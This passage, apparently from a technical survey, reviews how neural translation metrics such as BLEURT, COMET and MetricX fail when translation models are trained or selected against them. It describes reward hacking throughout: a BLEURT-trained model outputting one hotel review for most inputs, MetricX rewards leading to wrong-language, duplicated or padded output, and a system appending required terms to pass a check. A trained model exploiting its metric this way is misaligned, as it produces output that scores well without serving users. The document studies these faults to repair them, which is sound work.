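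Few direct tests of recent metrics cover numbers and names. None of the four challenge sets at WMT 2025 targeted them; the sets covered gender bias, low-quality output, African languages and translations that drift into irrelevant text. *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025) provides suitable material for English to German, with 100 number errors and 100 name errors among its 500 faulty test sentences. *Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (2026) notes that strong metrics may still struggle with names, measurement units and dates, but its source is a 2022 German–English challenge set from Avramidis and Macketanz.

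The newest study, *Do Evaluation Metrics Detect Errors in Classical Chinese to English Translations?* (2026), made targeted changes to translations and measured how each metric's score responded. Every metric detected scrambled or unrelated translations, but there were blind spots for wrong tenses, substituted titles and words translated in their modern sense, and no metric was reliable on all types of error. Blind spots of this general kind therefore persist in 2026. For numbers and names in well-studied languages, the planted-error tests suggest a large improvement since 2022, but neither Glushkova and colleagues nor Guerreiro and colleagues repeated the decoding that first exposed the fault.

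Some developers have stopped relying on a general metric for this job. SemEval-2025, a language-processing competition, included a name-translation task with 34 systems and ten language pairs. According to *When the Knowledge Base Becomes the Gold Standard* (2026), the task's official measure was a separate score for whether each name was translated correctly. Good wording in the rest of the sentence can't make up for a wrong name in such a score, but checks of this kind can be fooled. The article also describes a 2021 experiment by Alam and colleagues on required terminology, in which a system "cheated" by appending the required term to the end of its output, and a score that only checked whether the term was present did not catch it.

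## BLEURT: one sentence that scored well as a translation of anything

Training a model on a metric's score can lead to much stranger outputs than the fairly ordinary mistakes that MBR decoding with COMET revealed. Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, trained translation models on each of six metrics. Their English-to-German model trained on BLEURT produced almost the same text about a hotel for more than a third of the test sentences. BLEURT gave this text a high score whatever the reference was, so the paper calls it a universal translation.

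### Minimum risk training

Translation models normally learn from human translations one word at a time. Training raises the probability that the model assigns to each next word of the reference, and the quantity it minimises is the negative log-likelihood. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, adapted an older alternative to neural models, in which the model learns from scores for whole sentences. For each source sentence $x$, the current model generates a set of candidates $\mathcal{S}$. The metric compares each candidate $h$ with the reference $r$ and gives it a loss $\Delta(h,r)$, usually its score with the sign reversed. Training then minimises the expected loss, or risk:

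$$R(\theta)=\sum_{h\in\mathcal{S}}Q_\theta(h)\,\Delta(h,r),\qquad Q_\theta(h)=\frac{p_\theta(h\mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{h'\in\mathcal{S}}p_\theta(h'\mid x)^{\alpha}}.$$

$Q_\theta(h)$ is the candidate's probability, rescaled so that the probabilities in the set add up to 1, and $\alpha$ controls how strongly the most likely candidates dominate. Shen and colleagues give an example with three candidates whose losses are −1.0, −0.3 and −0.5. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 has a risk of −0.50. Shifting the probabilities to 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lowers the risk to −0.83.

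The gradient shows which way each update pushes:

$$\nabla_\theta R=\alpha\sum_{h\in\mathcal{S}}Q_\theta(h)\,\bigl[\Delta(h,r)-R(\theta)\bigr]\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(h\mid x).$$

As in REINFORCE, the update makes candidates more probable if they score above a baseline, here the weighted average, and less probable if they score below it. The reference affects the update only through the metric, so if the metric overrates a bad candidate, nothing else in the update corrects for it.

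Yan and colleagues first trained ordinary translation models between English and each of German, Chinese and Finnish, in both directions. They then fine-tuned each model with minimum risk training on one metric at a time, using 12 beam search candidates per sentence. They kept the version from each run that scored highest on its metric, as a developer watching only that metric would.

Three of the metrics (BLEURT, COMET and UniTE) are trained on human ratings. UniTE can score a translation against the reference alone or against the source and reference together, and Yan and colleagues tried both. The other three (BLEU, BERTScore and BARTScore) do not use ratings. BERTScore matches words by the vectors a language model assigns to them, and BARTScore uses the probability that the language model BART assigns to a text.

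### The collapse into German

The table shows how the English-to-German model's scores changed with each type of training. A fall of more than 100% means that a positive score became negative.

| Model trained on | That metric | BLEU | BERTScore | COMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | +0.7% | +0.7% | +0.7% | +4.6% |
| BLEURT | +15.0% | −100% | −107% | −435% |
| BARTScore | +92.2% | −100% | −177% | −574% |
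| COMET | +13.4% | −14.8% | −3.0% | +13.4% |
| UniTE, reference only | +19.1% | −31.7% | −11.5% | +2.7% |
| UniTE, source and reference | +21.7% | −39.1% | −15.3% | −4.3% |

With BLEURT as the reward, BLEU fell from 28.4 to zero while BLEURT rose by 15%. Of the 3,003 test outputs, 689 were the same German text, and another 386 were that text with only a capital letter changed. The text praises a hotel's location and staff, then repeats the praise in slightly different words. Both halves end in the non-word "hilfehilfsbereit", roughly "help-helpful".

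Yan and colleagues also scored this text against unrelated references. BLEURT gave it 0.87 against "123", 0.90 against the letter "a", and 0.83 against an English sentence wishing the reader sunshine. In its documentation, Google Research describes 0 as the score of a random output and 1 as that of a perfect one. These three scores are the clearest evidence that BLEURT itself is at fault, because they don't depend on how anyone trained the translation model.

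The hotel in this sentence probably came from the translation model's training data. Yan and colleagues found many hotel reviews in the English–German corpus, often with nearly identical sentences about clean rooms and friendly staff. This explains why the model could easily produce such a sentence, but not why BLEURT scored it so highly. A collapse doesn't require this corpus either, because the English-to-Chinese model was trained on a different one and also collapsed.

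BARTScore had universal translations of another kind. The German-to-English model trained on it produced one output more than any other, the word "Mallorca!" repeated over and over, which appeared 141 times. Repetition is easy for a language model to predict, so a metric based on predictability tends to score it well. Yan and colleagues also tried a variant of BARTScore that measures how well the candidate predicts the reference, and the model learned a suffix that it could add to a correct translation without lowering the score. Training on BARTScore ruined the translations in five of the six directions, all but Finnish to English.

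The drift was milder with COMET or UniTE as the reward. Across the six directions, BLEU fell by 3% to 15% with COMET and by 6% to 39% with UniTE. Yan and colleagues suggest that the models were moving towards translations that had the right meaning in different words, and that these two metrics may be more robust. But both metrics build on XLM-RoBERTa, so a rise in one is only weak evidence that a rise in the other reflects better translations. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot reveal a fault that all the metrics share. It could also miss a fault as narrow as COMET's small penalty for wrong numbers, because a wrong digit hardly changes the rest of the sentence.

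### Why not into English?

BLEURT did not cause a collapse in any of the three directions into English. The last column of the table gives the training step at which the BLEURT score peaked.

| Direction | BLEURT | BLEU | COMET | Steps to peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | +15.0% | −100% | −435% | 5,750 |
| English to Chinese | +29.0% | −97% | −349% | 3,500 |
| English to Finnish | +2.2% | −51% | −8% | 1,400 |
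| German to English | +0.4% | −1% | +3% | 100 |
| Chinese to English | +1.7% | −7% | +12% | 550 |
| Finnish to English | +0.3% | −4% | +1% | 250 |

One plausible reason is that BLEURT had more English to learn from. In *Learning Compact Metrics for MT*, Pu, Chung and colleagues (2021) note that the ratings used to train the model behind this version of BLEURT were heavily skewed towards English. But BLEURT may still have universal translations in English, because training searches only near what the translation model already produces, and in these runs it peaked early without reaching any.

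An earlier experiment with the original, English-only BLEURT supports the same conclusion and included human evaluation. Shu, Yoo and Ha (2021), in *Reward Optimization for Neural Machine Translation with Learned Metrics*, trained models to translate German, Romanian, Russian and Japanese into English. They used a ranking loss instead of minimum risk training, raising the probability of the best-scoring of ten candidates relative to the worst. BLEURT rose in all four language pairs and BLEU fell in three, most steeply for Japanese, from 28.8 to 20.8.

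Crowd workers then compared the new translations with the old ones for German, Russian and Japanese, mostly by checking them against the reference. For Japanese, they rated the BLEURT-trained model's translation more adequate in 26% of cases and the original model's in 29%, with the rest tied. Over all three languages, they preferred the trained model on coverage (whether any meaning is missing) in 23% of cases and the original in 17%, and the two models tied on fluency. With at most 150 comparisons in total, these differences are too small to establish an improvement. But the Japanese result shows that BLEU can fall by more than a quarter without raters seeing a clear loss of quality.

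That matters for reading Yan and colleagues' results, because they had no human raters. A collapse can be recognised without them, since one hotel review cannot be the right translation of a thousand different sentences. But human raters are needed to judge the drift under COMET and UniTE, because a 15% fall in BLEU could mean worse translations or merely different wording, and the other metrics in the study are not enough to tell which.

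### The synthetic data in BLEURT's training

BLEURT's developers used synthetic data from the start, which makes it an awkward case for anyone who hopes to repair metrics with such data. In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) made about 6.5 million altered versions of 1.8 million passages from English Wikipedia. They masked up to 15 words in a passage and had a language model fill the gaps, or translated the passage into another language and back. They also deleted random words from about 30% of the results, to prepare the metric for truncated and empty outputs.

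No human rated these pairs. Sellam and colleagues first trained the metric to predict nine automatic signals for each pair, including its BLEU and BERTScore values and whether one sentence logically follows from the other. They then trained it on human ratings.

This stage made BLEURT more robust in a test that trained it on low-rated translations and evaluated it on high-rated ones, to imitate scoring systems better than those in its training data. BLEURT stayed ahead of BLEU and BERTScore at all but the most extreme skew between training and test ratings, whereas without the synthetic stage it fell behind BLEU once the skew was strong. But the systems that produced the better translations had not been trained to score well on BLEURT.

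Yan and colleagues tested a later, multilingual version, BLEURT-20, which was trained on different synthetic data. Pu and colleagues trained their large model directly on human ratings, without the Wikipedia stage. They altered Wikipedia sentences to produce 84 million pairs in 13 languages, but used these to teach smaller models to reproduce the large model's scores. According to Google's page *BLEURT Checkpoints*, BLEURT-20 learned from about 430,000 rated pairs and 160,000 synthetic ones. Some of the synthetic pairs used exact copies of the reference as examples of perfect translations, and the rest used random strings of tokens (words or pieces of words) as examples of catastrophic ones.

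Neither recipe includes anything much like the hotel text, which is mostly readable German unrelated to the reference. The Wikipedia alterations all start from the reference, so they usually keep some of its content. The catastrophic examples for BLEURT-20 are unrelated to the reference, but they are also gibberish. A network could separate them from perfect copies by checking whether the candidate looks like language, without comparing it with the reference. Google Research's documentation says that the synthetic noise makes the distinction between adequacy and fluency "somewhat fuzzy".

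More random alterations would not necessarily have helped. If one alteration in a billion produced the kind of text that BLEURT overrates, a sample of 6.5 million would have less than a 1% chance of containing one. Minimum risk training can reach a text that random alteration would almost never produce, because each update moves the model towards the candidates that BLEURT scores highest, and the next candidates come from the updated model.

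Yan and colleagues suggest that synthetic data may have contributed to the fault, citing research on translation models in which data augmentation amplified hallucinations. This remains a hypothesis, since they did not retrain BLEURT without its synthetic pairs and repeat the experiment. BARTScore also has universal translations although nobody trained it to score translations, so synthetic examples of bad translations are not necessary for such a fault. COMET did not collapse, but it uses a different language model from BLEURT and also takes the source sentence as input. Access to the source can't be the whole explanation, because the version of UniTE that uses the reference but not the source did not collapse either.

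### Two ways to prevent the collapse

Yan and colleagues tried two repairs on the English-to-German model, and neither changes BLEURT. One adds the ordinary likelihood loss back into training:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}.$$

A model that outputs a hotel review for every sentence gives very low probabilities to the words of the real references, so its likelihood loss is very large. *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning* (2017) had already combined sentence-level and word-level losses of this kind. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, $\lambda$ worked best at 0.4 or 0.6, so the likelihood loss needed roughly half the weight. BLEU and BERTScore then held steady while BLEURT, COMET and UniTE rose.

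Stopping training earlier is a serious alternative to this repair. Before the collapse, training on BLEURT alone had produced larger gains in BLEURT, COMET and UniTE than the combined loss did, though BLEU and BERTScore had begun to fall. Yan and colleagues prefer the combined loss because it is more stable and balanced across metrics. Human raters would need to judge which version translates better.

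The other repair combines BLEURT with a second metric, so that a text has to score well on both. Adding BERTScore prevented the collapse and still significantly raised COMET and UniTE. Adding COMET instead raised COMET and UniTE by about 14.5%, compared with 13.4% and 10–11% for training on COMET alone. The combination works here because COMET gives the hotel text a very low score. It would offer little protection against an error that neither metric penalises. A later experiment with human raters is a better test of ensembles.

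To check that the repetition had gone, Yan and colleagues calculated the entropy of the outputs,

$$H=-\sum_i f_i\log_2 f_i,$$

where $f_i$ is the share of test outputs made up by sentence $i$. If all 3,003 outputs are different, the entropy is $\log_2 3003$, or 11.55. The model trained on BLEURT alone had an entropy of 6.58, about as much variety as 96 equally common sentences would give. Both ensembles reached 11.55, the same as the human references, so practically every output was different again.

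This is good evidence that the ensembles removed the universal translation, but it doesn't show whether the new outputs are correct. The gains in COMET and UniTE don't show this either, because COMET was part of the reward in one ensemble and UniTE is closely related to COMET.

### The same problem with a newer metric

Training on newer metrics can fail in a similar way. Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Mending the Holes*, used MetricX-24 as a reward for translation into languages with few human translations to learn from. They had no references, so they ran it as a QE metric. Its scale runs from −25 to 0, where 0 is perfect. For an English sentence that the model should have translated into Chinese, MetricX-24 gave −3.08 to an English paraphrase and −2.36 to a Korean translation. In some translation directions, models trained on such scores ended up repeating the source.

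Liu and colleagues left the metric unchanged and added separate checks to the reward. A word-alignment score measures how many words in the source and translation have a counterpart in the other text, which penalises omissions and additions. But a word copied from the source matches itself perfectly, so this score could encourage translations that mix two languages. They therefore used a language detector to mask foreign passages before the alignment is scored, and gave −25 to any output in the wrong language.

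With this reward, an 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 57 to 67 across more than 1,400 language directions, as judged by the language model Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini was not part of the reward, so this is better evidence of improvement than a rise in MetricX would be. MetricX needed a workaround even though Juraska and colleagues had already trained it on synthetic bad translations, including fluent sentences unrelated to the source.

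## MetricX: training a metric on synthetic bad translations

Google's translation researchers have trained MetricX partly on synthetic examples since 2023 and have published how they make and label them. They began with two simple kinds of example and had seven by MetricX-24. In their tests, the metric learned to recognise most of the faults they had planted, while its agreement with human ratings hardly changed. They didn't train or select a translation system with the repaired metric to see whether new faults would appear, but later work did.

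### Copies and empty strings

A reference-based metric should score an exact copy of the reference at least as high as a machine translation worded differently. Juraska, Finkelstein and colleagues (2023) found in *MetricX-23* that their metric often failed to do this. On pairs from DEMETR, a version trained on DA ratings scored the copy higher in only 31% of cases. Machine translations seldom match the reference word for word, so the training data probably had too few exact matches for the network to learn from.

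To repair the metric, Juraska and colleagues added synthetic examples to its training data. They copied about 180,000 references as candidate translations and gave them the best label on the scale, then made the same number of examples with an empty candidate and gave those the worst label. These labels require a scale with fixed ends, which z-normalised ratings lack, but the team had already clipped the ratings to a range from −1 to 1.

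As the synthetic share rose to 2% of the DA data, accuracy on copies approached 100%, but agreement with human ratings of single segments slowly fell, so 1% was chosen as a compromise. With MQM data, adding 2% synthetic data raised accuracy on copies from 80–90% to nearly 99% and also improved agreement with the raters.

The full recipe trained the metric first on DA ratings and then on MQM ratings, so the synthetic examples could be added at either stage. The table gives averages over three runs. Agreement is measured on pairs of translations of the same segment. It is the share of pairs that the metric and the raters put in the same order or both scored as equal.

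| Synthetic examples in | Copy scored higher | Agreement, English to German | Agreement, Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither stage | 46.2% | 61.5% | 54.1% |
| DA stage only | 82.0% | 61.5% | 53.7% |
| MQM stage only | 91.9% | 61.6% | 54.1% |
| Both stages | 97.5% | 61.4% | 53.6% |

When synthetic examples were used only in the DA stage, accuracy on copies was 91% before the MQM stage, but training on MQM ratings alone then undid part of the improvement. A team that fine-tunes a repaired metric on its own ratings may lose part of the improvement in the same way. Google entered the version with synthetic examples only in the MQM stage, because the researchers didn't try using them in both stages until after the deadline. The gains in the table are for copies, since this part of DEMETR doesn't test empty translations.

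### Seven kinds of synthetic example

Google widened the range of synthetic examples before it released the metric to the public. The model page for that release, *MetricX-23*, describes examples from about 43 language pairs, with 500 per target language for most kinds. Truncated, duplicated, unrelated and nonsensical translations all received the worst possible label, so a translation missing one sentence out of several got the same label as random words.

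MetricX-24 changed that and uses seven kinds of synthetic example. It is a hybrid metric, meaning one model can score a translation using the source, the reference or both. The labels are on the MQM scale, which runs from 0 (perfect) to 25 (worst).

| Kind | How the example is made | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | An empty string as the candidate | 25 |
| Gibberish | Random words from the target-language references, similar in length to the reference | 25 |
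| Fluent but unrelated | The reference for some other segment, similar in length | 25 |
| Undertranslation | A candidate with one sentence removed or, alternatively, with words cut from the end | 5–25 |
| Duplication | A candidate written twice, with a space between | 25 |
| Missing punctuation | A reference without its final punctuation mark | 1 |
| Matching the reference | An exact copy of the reference | 0 |

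Some of these labels match MQM's own weights for a garbled passage (25) and a major error (5), so they need little guesswork. Duplication is harder to label, because the first half of the text may be a good translation and a rater might mark the rest as a single major error. Juraska and colleagues label these examples 25 in their list of categories but 15 in a worked example. The label of 1 for missing punctuation is ten times the weight that Freitag and colleagues' MQM scheme gives a minor punctuation error.

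MetricX-24 was also trained on a far smaller share of synthetic data than the COMET experiments, which used 10% or 40%. The ratios of 1 to 100 and 1 to 5,000 applied to each kind of synthetic example separately. With the duplication examples left out, the remaining six kinds together made up roughly 6% of the data in the DA stage and 0.1% in the next.

### What the synthetic examples changed

To measure the effect, Juraska and colleagues trained two versions of the hybrid model, one on MQM ratings alone and one on MQM ratings plus synthetic examples. The table shows how often each version ordered a test pair correctly, which means scoring the undamaged translation higher for the first four faults and scoring the copy of the reference above a machine translation in the last row.

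| Test | MQM ratings alone | With synthetic examples |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 51% | 94% |
| Fluent but unrelated | 81% | 99% |
| Undertranslation | 69% | 96% |
| Missing punctuation | 84% | 85% |
| Matching the reference | 76% | 80% |

A metric trained only on professional ratings was no better than chance (50%) at telling a translation from an empty string. The raters had hardly any empty translations to mark, and the metric had no other way to learn that an empty translation is bad. Adding a few synthetic examples corrected most of these mistakes, along with most of those on unrelated text and undertranslations.

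But adding ordinary human DA ratings, with no synthetic examples, also repaired many of the faults. This is plausible because DA ratings cover many more languages and go back to 2015, when translation systems made worse mistakes. Since the finished metric also uses DA ratings, the synthetic examples probably contribute less to it than the table suggests.

Accuracy on duplicated translations also rose, so the developers could leave that set out. The metric may have learned a general rule from the other kinds, such as that a candidate should correspond to the source or reference as a whole. It may also have given duplicates low scores for the wrong reason, because they are twice as long as they should be and MetricX-24 has a separate problem with long text.

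The weak result for copies of the reference is odd, given that the 2023 version reached nearly 99% on MQM data. One possible reason is the amount of synthetic training data, which was 2% for the 2023 version. Another is that the 2023 metric judged translations only against the reference, so a copy was perfect by definition, whereas the hybrid also uses the source. If the reference is a poor translation and the metric scores a better machine translation above it, this test counts that as an error, but it isn't one that matters to a user.

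Adding the synthetic examples barely changed the metric's agreement with human ratings, which is an advantage over the 2023 experiment with DA data. As with COMET, the small change also means that the usual validation would not have revealed the fault, since competition systems almost never return an empty string.

### Labels that taught the opposite

Missing punctuation is the clearest failure in the table. Juraska and colleagues trace it to the labels. They removed the final punctuation mark from references and labelled the results 1, which assumes that each reference was otherwise perfect, but many were not. Suppose raters would give an intact reference 4 points for its errors. Without its full stop it should get slightly more than 4, but the synthetic label is 1, so in the training data deleting the full stop appears to improve the translation.

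More generally, let $q$ be the score that raters would give the intact text and $\delta$ the penalty for the missing mark. The correct label and the one used were

$$y_{\text{correct}}=q+\delta,\qquad y_{\text{used}}=1.$$

The two versions are in the wrong order whenever $q$ is greater than 1. Amrhein and Sennrich avoided this by subtracting their penalty from an existing human rating. Their method keeps every pair in the right order even if the penalty is the wrong size. It requires a human rating of the undamaged text, which most references lack, but the MetricX developers could have removed punctuation from rated machine translations instead.

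The same assumption is harmless for a label of 25, because an unrelated sentence is a terrible translation however well it translates something else. Label noise matters most where the fault is small compared with the ordinary variation in quality.

Synthetic examples made the metric less accurate on punctuation when it worked without a reference. This is probably because the examples were human translations with a missing full stop, labelled almost perfect. If ordinary machine translations in the training data had worse ratings on average, the metric could learn to treat a missing full stop as a sign of quality.

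The loss function may also have contributed. Suppose the label is 0 for the reference and 1 for the version without its full stop, and the network scores both at 0.5. The squared error is only 0.25 for each. Scoring an empty string at 5 instead of 25 gives a squared error of 400. Training therefore pushes the network much harder to correct the second mistake, and missing small faults adds almost nothing to the loss, even when the labels are right.

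### A bias against long text

Google later added synthetic examples to address the opposite fault, where the metric penalises something that isn't wrong. According to *MetricX-24 (XXL)*, Google's page for the largest public model, that release includes an eighth kind of synthetic example, perfect translations of segments several sentences long, which was not ready for the 2024 competition. These examples were meant to make the metric less harsh on long translations of long sources.

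*Penalizing Length* found that the bias was still present in 2025, at least in the version it tested, MetricX-24 without a reference. The experiment scored the first segment of professionally translated documents, then the first two together, and so on up to five. Across ten target languages, the five-segment passages scored 4 to 8 points out of 100 lower than the single segments. This equals 1 to 2 points on the MQM scale, or one or two minor errors.

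Whether the whole drop is bias depends on how good the translations were. The study treats them as error-free because professionals had revised them, often by rewriting them completely. MQM adds up errors, so a drop of this size would be correct if a strict rater would find one minor error in every two to four segments. The study accepts that such errors could explain some decline but considers the drops too large to be explained this way, especially those of language models used as judges. It also found that MetricX-24's training data had few long error-free examples, and that correcting for length during training made the scores stable.

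In a second experiment in the same study, more relevant to choosing between translations, two professionals per language pair compared a shorter and a longer version of the same text. The study kept 1,759 pairs that both professionals rated equal. MetricX-24 rated the shorter version better in 56% of cases for translation out of English and 52% into English. The preference is mild, but someone who uses the metric to pick one of many candidates applies it to every sentence. It is also surprising, because training on synthetic undertranslations should have made the metric penalise text that is too short.

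### How much the accuracy figures can tell us

The same recipes produced the training and test examples for MetricX-24, so its 96% accuracy on undertranslation was measured only on text from which a script had removed a sentence or the last few words. A translation system is more likely to drop a clause in the middle and join the rest smoothly.

Google had already used a test set of this kind to choose how much synthetic data to mix into the public version of MetricX-23. Google says it wanted to make the metric robust to the chosen faults without losing agreement with human ratings. This is a sensible way to tune a metric, but accuracy on the examples used for tuning overestimates accuracy on new ones.

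Juraska and colleagues also trained each version of MetricX-24 only once, so chance could easily explain the rise from 84% to 85%, and perhaps the four-point gain on copies, though not the rise from 51% to 94%.

We also can't tell the size of the penalty from a correct ordering, as COMET's trouble with wrong numbers showed. MetricX-24 passes the test even if it scores an undertranslation only a tenth of a point worse than the complete version.

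Accuracy that looks high for single pairs can be low under selection. Imagine a pool with one complete translation and 20 truncated ones, and suppose that each truncated one has an independent 4% chance of scoring higher than the complete one. The probability that at least one does so is

$$1-0.96^{20}\approx 0.56.$$

In practice, a metric's mistakes are not independent. It tends to misjudge similar candidates in similar ways, so the true figure could be much lower. But training can also push a translation system towards the kinds of truncation that the metric fails to penalise, which raises the figure.

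### xCOMET and errors from other sources

For a similar reason, Guerreiro and colleagues added three kinds of synthetic hallucination to the MQM data when developing xCOMET. Professional annotators mark few critical errors because competition systems make few. The first kind replaces the translation with a random sentence, much like MetricX's unrelated translations. The second replaces it with the translation of a different sentence that a language model rates as similar in meaning to the source, which is harder to detect because the topic alone doesn't give it away. The third repeats a phrase of two to four words from the translation up to ten times.

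They then tested xCOMET on errors made by a separate tool, SMAUG, instead of their own scripts. SMAUG changed numbers and names, which xCOMET mostly caught, but it also inserted negations, added text and rewrote passages. On translations from Chinese, the larger xCOMET marked no errors in 0.2% of those with a changed negation, 10.7% of those with added text and 17.0% of those with a rewritten passage. The smaller one missed only 3.7% of the additions and 5.0% of the rewrites. Some of the translations counted as misses may not contain real errors, since SMAUG tends to make fluent changes and sometimes produces something close to a paraphrase.

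A better test used about 3,400 real machine translations from German to English, including hallucinations, omissions and wrong names. The table gives the probability that a metric scores a randomly chosen hallucination below a randomly chosen other translation. Detached hallucinations are unrelated to the source, and repetitive ones repeat a word or phrase. COMET-22 is a 2022 version of COMET.

| Metric | Fully detached | Repetitive |
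|---|---|---|
| BLEURT-20 | 0.892 | 0.799 |
| COMET-22 | 0.878 | 0.883 |
| xCOMET, smaller | 0.907 | 0.922 |
| xCOMET, larger | 0.964 | 0.844 |

The larger xCOMET did best on detached hallucinations and scored more than 90% of them below 10 out of 100. One hallucinated translation praises friendly staff and a clean room, although the German source only recommends booking early. The translation resembles the text that BLEURT scored so highly, but xCOMET marked all of it as a critical error.

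On repetitive hallucinations, the larger xCOMET did worse than COMET-22, even though its training data contained synthetic examples of them. The synthetic examples are very regular. One repeats "the island" six times in a row. A real example from the benchmark is a question about whether the whole pancreas is "removed from each pancreas of pancreas". A metric could learn to detect the first pattern and still miss the second. This mismatch can't fully explain the result, though, because the smaller xCOMET had the same training data and did best of all.

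These tests are more independent than the ones for MetricX-24, but they don't isolate the effect of the synthetic data, because Guerreiro and colleagues did not report results for a version of xCOMET trained without it.

### Training translation models on the repaired metric

Liu and colleagues used the public version of MetricX-24, trained with all its synthetic data, as a reward, which put it under much stronger optimisation pressure than its developers' tests had. Their 8-billion-parameter model, LLaMAX3, answered in the wrong language 7.7% of the time before this training and 92.4% of the time after training on MetricX's score alone. The average output shrank from 83 tokens to 40, while the references averaged 62. Token counts vary between languages, so the shorter outputs did not necessarily leave anything out.

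Synthetic examples alone could not have fully solved this problem, because the metric needed another input. Without a reference, MetricX-24 receives only the source and the candidate, and neither indicates which language the translation should be in. It therefore has no basis for penalising a good Korean translation of an English sentence when the user asked for Chinese.

Adding a language check to the reward cut wrong-language outputs to 4.0%, but the reward had another weakness. For translation into the main test languages, a BLEU variant fell from 18.8 for the untrained model to 13.7, while xCOMET rose from 69.5 to 73.0. Liu and colleagues attribute the fall to added content. In one example, a translation with an invented clause at the end scored −2.05, close to the perfect score of 0. They then added a word-alignment score, which raised the BLEU variant to 20.9 and cut the average length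 to 65 tokens, close to that of the references.

In an early trial, MetricX's score led a model of 0.5 billion parameters to duplicate its translations. Every output gave the translation twice, with the label "Chinese translation" in between, and one example scored −2.91. The much larger models did not do this. Liu and colleagues think the hybrid design is the cause, because a metric that sometimes receives a reference after the candidate can treat the second copy as a reference. MetricX's developers had thought they could leave duplication out of the training data. Their test for MetricX-24 had used duplicates separated by a space, and nobody had thought to write a rule for copies separated by a label.

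People preferred translations from the model trained with the full reward to those from the original model. For Azerbaijani to Portuguese, they chose the new translation in 42% of cases and the old one in 24%. For English to Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. So MetricX-24 was useful as part of a reward, even though using it alone had been disastrous.

Google's *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes translation models trained on five rewards at once: MetricX-24 without a reference, a model that marks errors, chrF, a judge of naturalness and a general reward model. The developers had already used MetricX-24 to choose among 128 candidate translations when creating training data. In tests of translation from English into 55 languages and dialects, MetricX scores improved in every direction, and professional MQM ratings of the largest model improved in seven of ten directions.

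The exceptions were the two directions into German, where quality stayed about level, and Japanese to English, where the error total rose from 11.6 to 13.4. For English to German, MetricX's estimate had improved from 1.63 to 1.19 on another test set, while the error total from human evaluation rose from 2.2 to 2.3. The loss in Japanese to English came from mistranslated names, and other kinds of error declined. MetricX may have caused the errors in names. None of its seven kinds of synthetic example involves names, which were also a weak point of COMET, and examples of gross faults do little to train a metric to detect wrong names. But the evidence doesn't prove it, since the training changed many things at once and the 55 directions did not include Japanese to English.

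### What MetricX-25 kept and changed

MetricX-25 uses the same synthetic data in both stages of training. The main change is that it is built on Gemma 3 instead of mT5, an older multilingual model of similar size. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* reports higher agreement with human ratings of single segments. The largest gain was for Japanese to Chinese, where agreement rose from 53.9% to 57.7%. Results for ranking whole systems were mixed. Each experiment was again run only once.

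The new metric also receives the names of the source and target languages. The developers wanted it to recognise when text should stay untranslated, and to judge translations between dialects without assuming that most of the text had been left untranslated. The language names could also help it penalise a translation into the wrong language, which MetricX-24 could not do without a reference. The paper reports no results for wrong-language translations or for any of the seven kinds of fault, so it is unclear whether the repairs carried over to the new model.

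MetricX-25 also removes the upper limit on scores, which could weaken the penalty for empty output. Earlier versions limited scores to 25, but human MQM totals for long passages can now go higher. The synthetic examples still have labels of at most 25, which the developers consider reasonable because most of those examples are single sentences. For a long document, however, a real translation with six major errors would total 30. If the metric has learned to score an empty output at 25, the empty output would get the better, lower score.

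## Choosing among 128 translations by metric, checked by human raters

Most of the damage described so far came from training on a metric or choosing among poor samples. Kovacs and colleagues tested a milder and more common use, choosing among the outputs of a strong language model. They drew 128 translations of each source segment from Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro and used each of many metrics to pick one. They used MBR decoding with reference-based metrics and ordinary reranking with QE metrics. Human raters then marked errors under MQM for 400 source segments in each of six language pairs. The baseline was greedy decoding, which produces a single translation without using a metric.

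Choosing with MetricX cut the average MetricX error score from 1.58 to 0.656, equivalent to almost one fewer minor error per segment. Several other neural metrics also improved, so checking with a second metric would have seemed to confirm the gain. But in the human ratings, no single metric gave a general improvement over greedy decoding, and some led to significantly worse translations.

### An earlier warning

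Two years earlier, in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Fernandes, Farinhas and colleagues (2022) had found a similar gap with older translation models. They tested two large models trained on more than 20 million human-translated sentence pairs and two small models trained on about 200,000, with beam search as the baseline.

They compared four ways of choosing a translation. The simplest picked whichever of 200 candidates scored highest on COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no reference. Another was MBR decoding with COMET, over 50 candidates. A "tuned" reranker used a weighted sum of four QE metrics and the translation model's own log-probability, with weights chosen to maximise COMET on separate data. The last method used the tuned reranker to shorten the list and then MBR decoding to choose from it. The table gives human ratings from 1 (no overlap in meaning)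 to 5 (perfect).

| Translation chosen by | English to German, large model | English to Russian, large model | English to German, small model | English to French, small model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 4.28 | 3.62 | 3.68 | 3.92 |
| COMET-QE | 4.19 | 3.25 | 3.67 | 3.63 |
| MBR with COMET | 4.27 | 3.66 | 3.79 | 4.05 |
| Tuned reranker | 4.33 | 3.65 | 3.90 | 4.05 |
| Tuned reranker, then MBR | 4.30 | 3.72 | 3.83 | 4.09 |

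Reranking with COMET-QE raised the COMET score and lowered the human rating in all four columns, though one rating fell by only 0.01. For English to Russian, COMET rose from 0.54 to 0.62 while the human rating fell from 3.62 to 3.25. Professional annotators then counted errors in the large models' output. Between beam search and COMET-QE, critical errors in Russian rose from 49 to 80, and major errors in German rose from 139 to 204.

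Fernandes and colleagues concluded that a learned metric correlates less with human judgement once it, or a closely related metric, has been used as the optimisation target. In the first column, for example, COMET ranked beam search last of the five methods, while the human raters ranked it third. The only exception they found was the tuned reranker.

### Why a second metric doesn't settle it

The usual advice is to choose translations with one metric and evaluate them with another. This works only if the two metrics make different mistakes, and metrics with similar training data and architectures probably make many of the same ones.

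A small extension of the earlier toy example shows how much this matters. Let metric $k$ give a candidate the score

$$S_k=Q+C+E_k,$$

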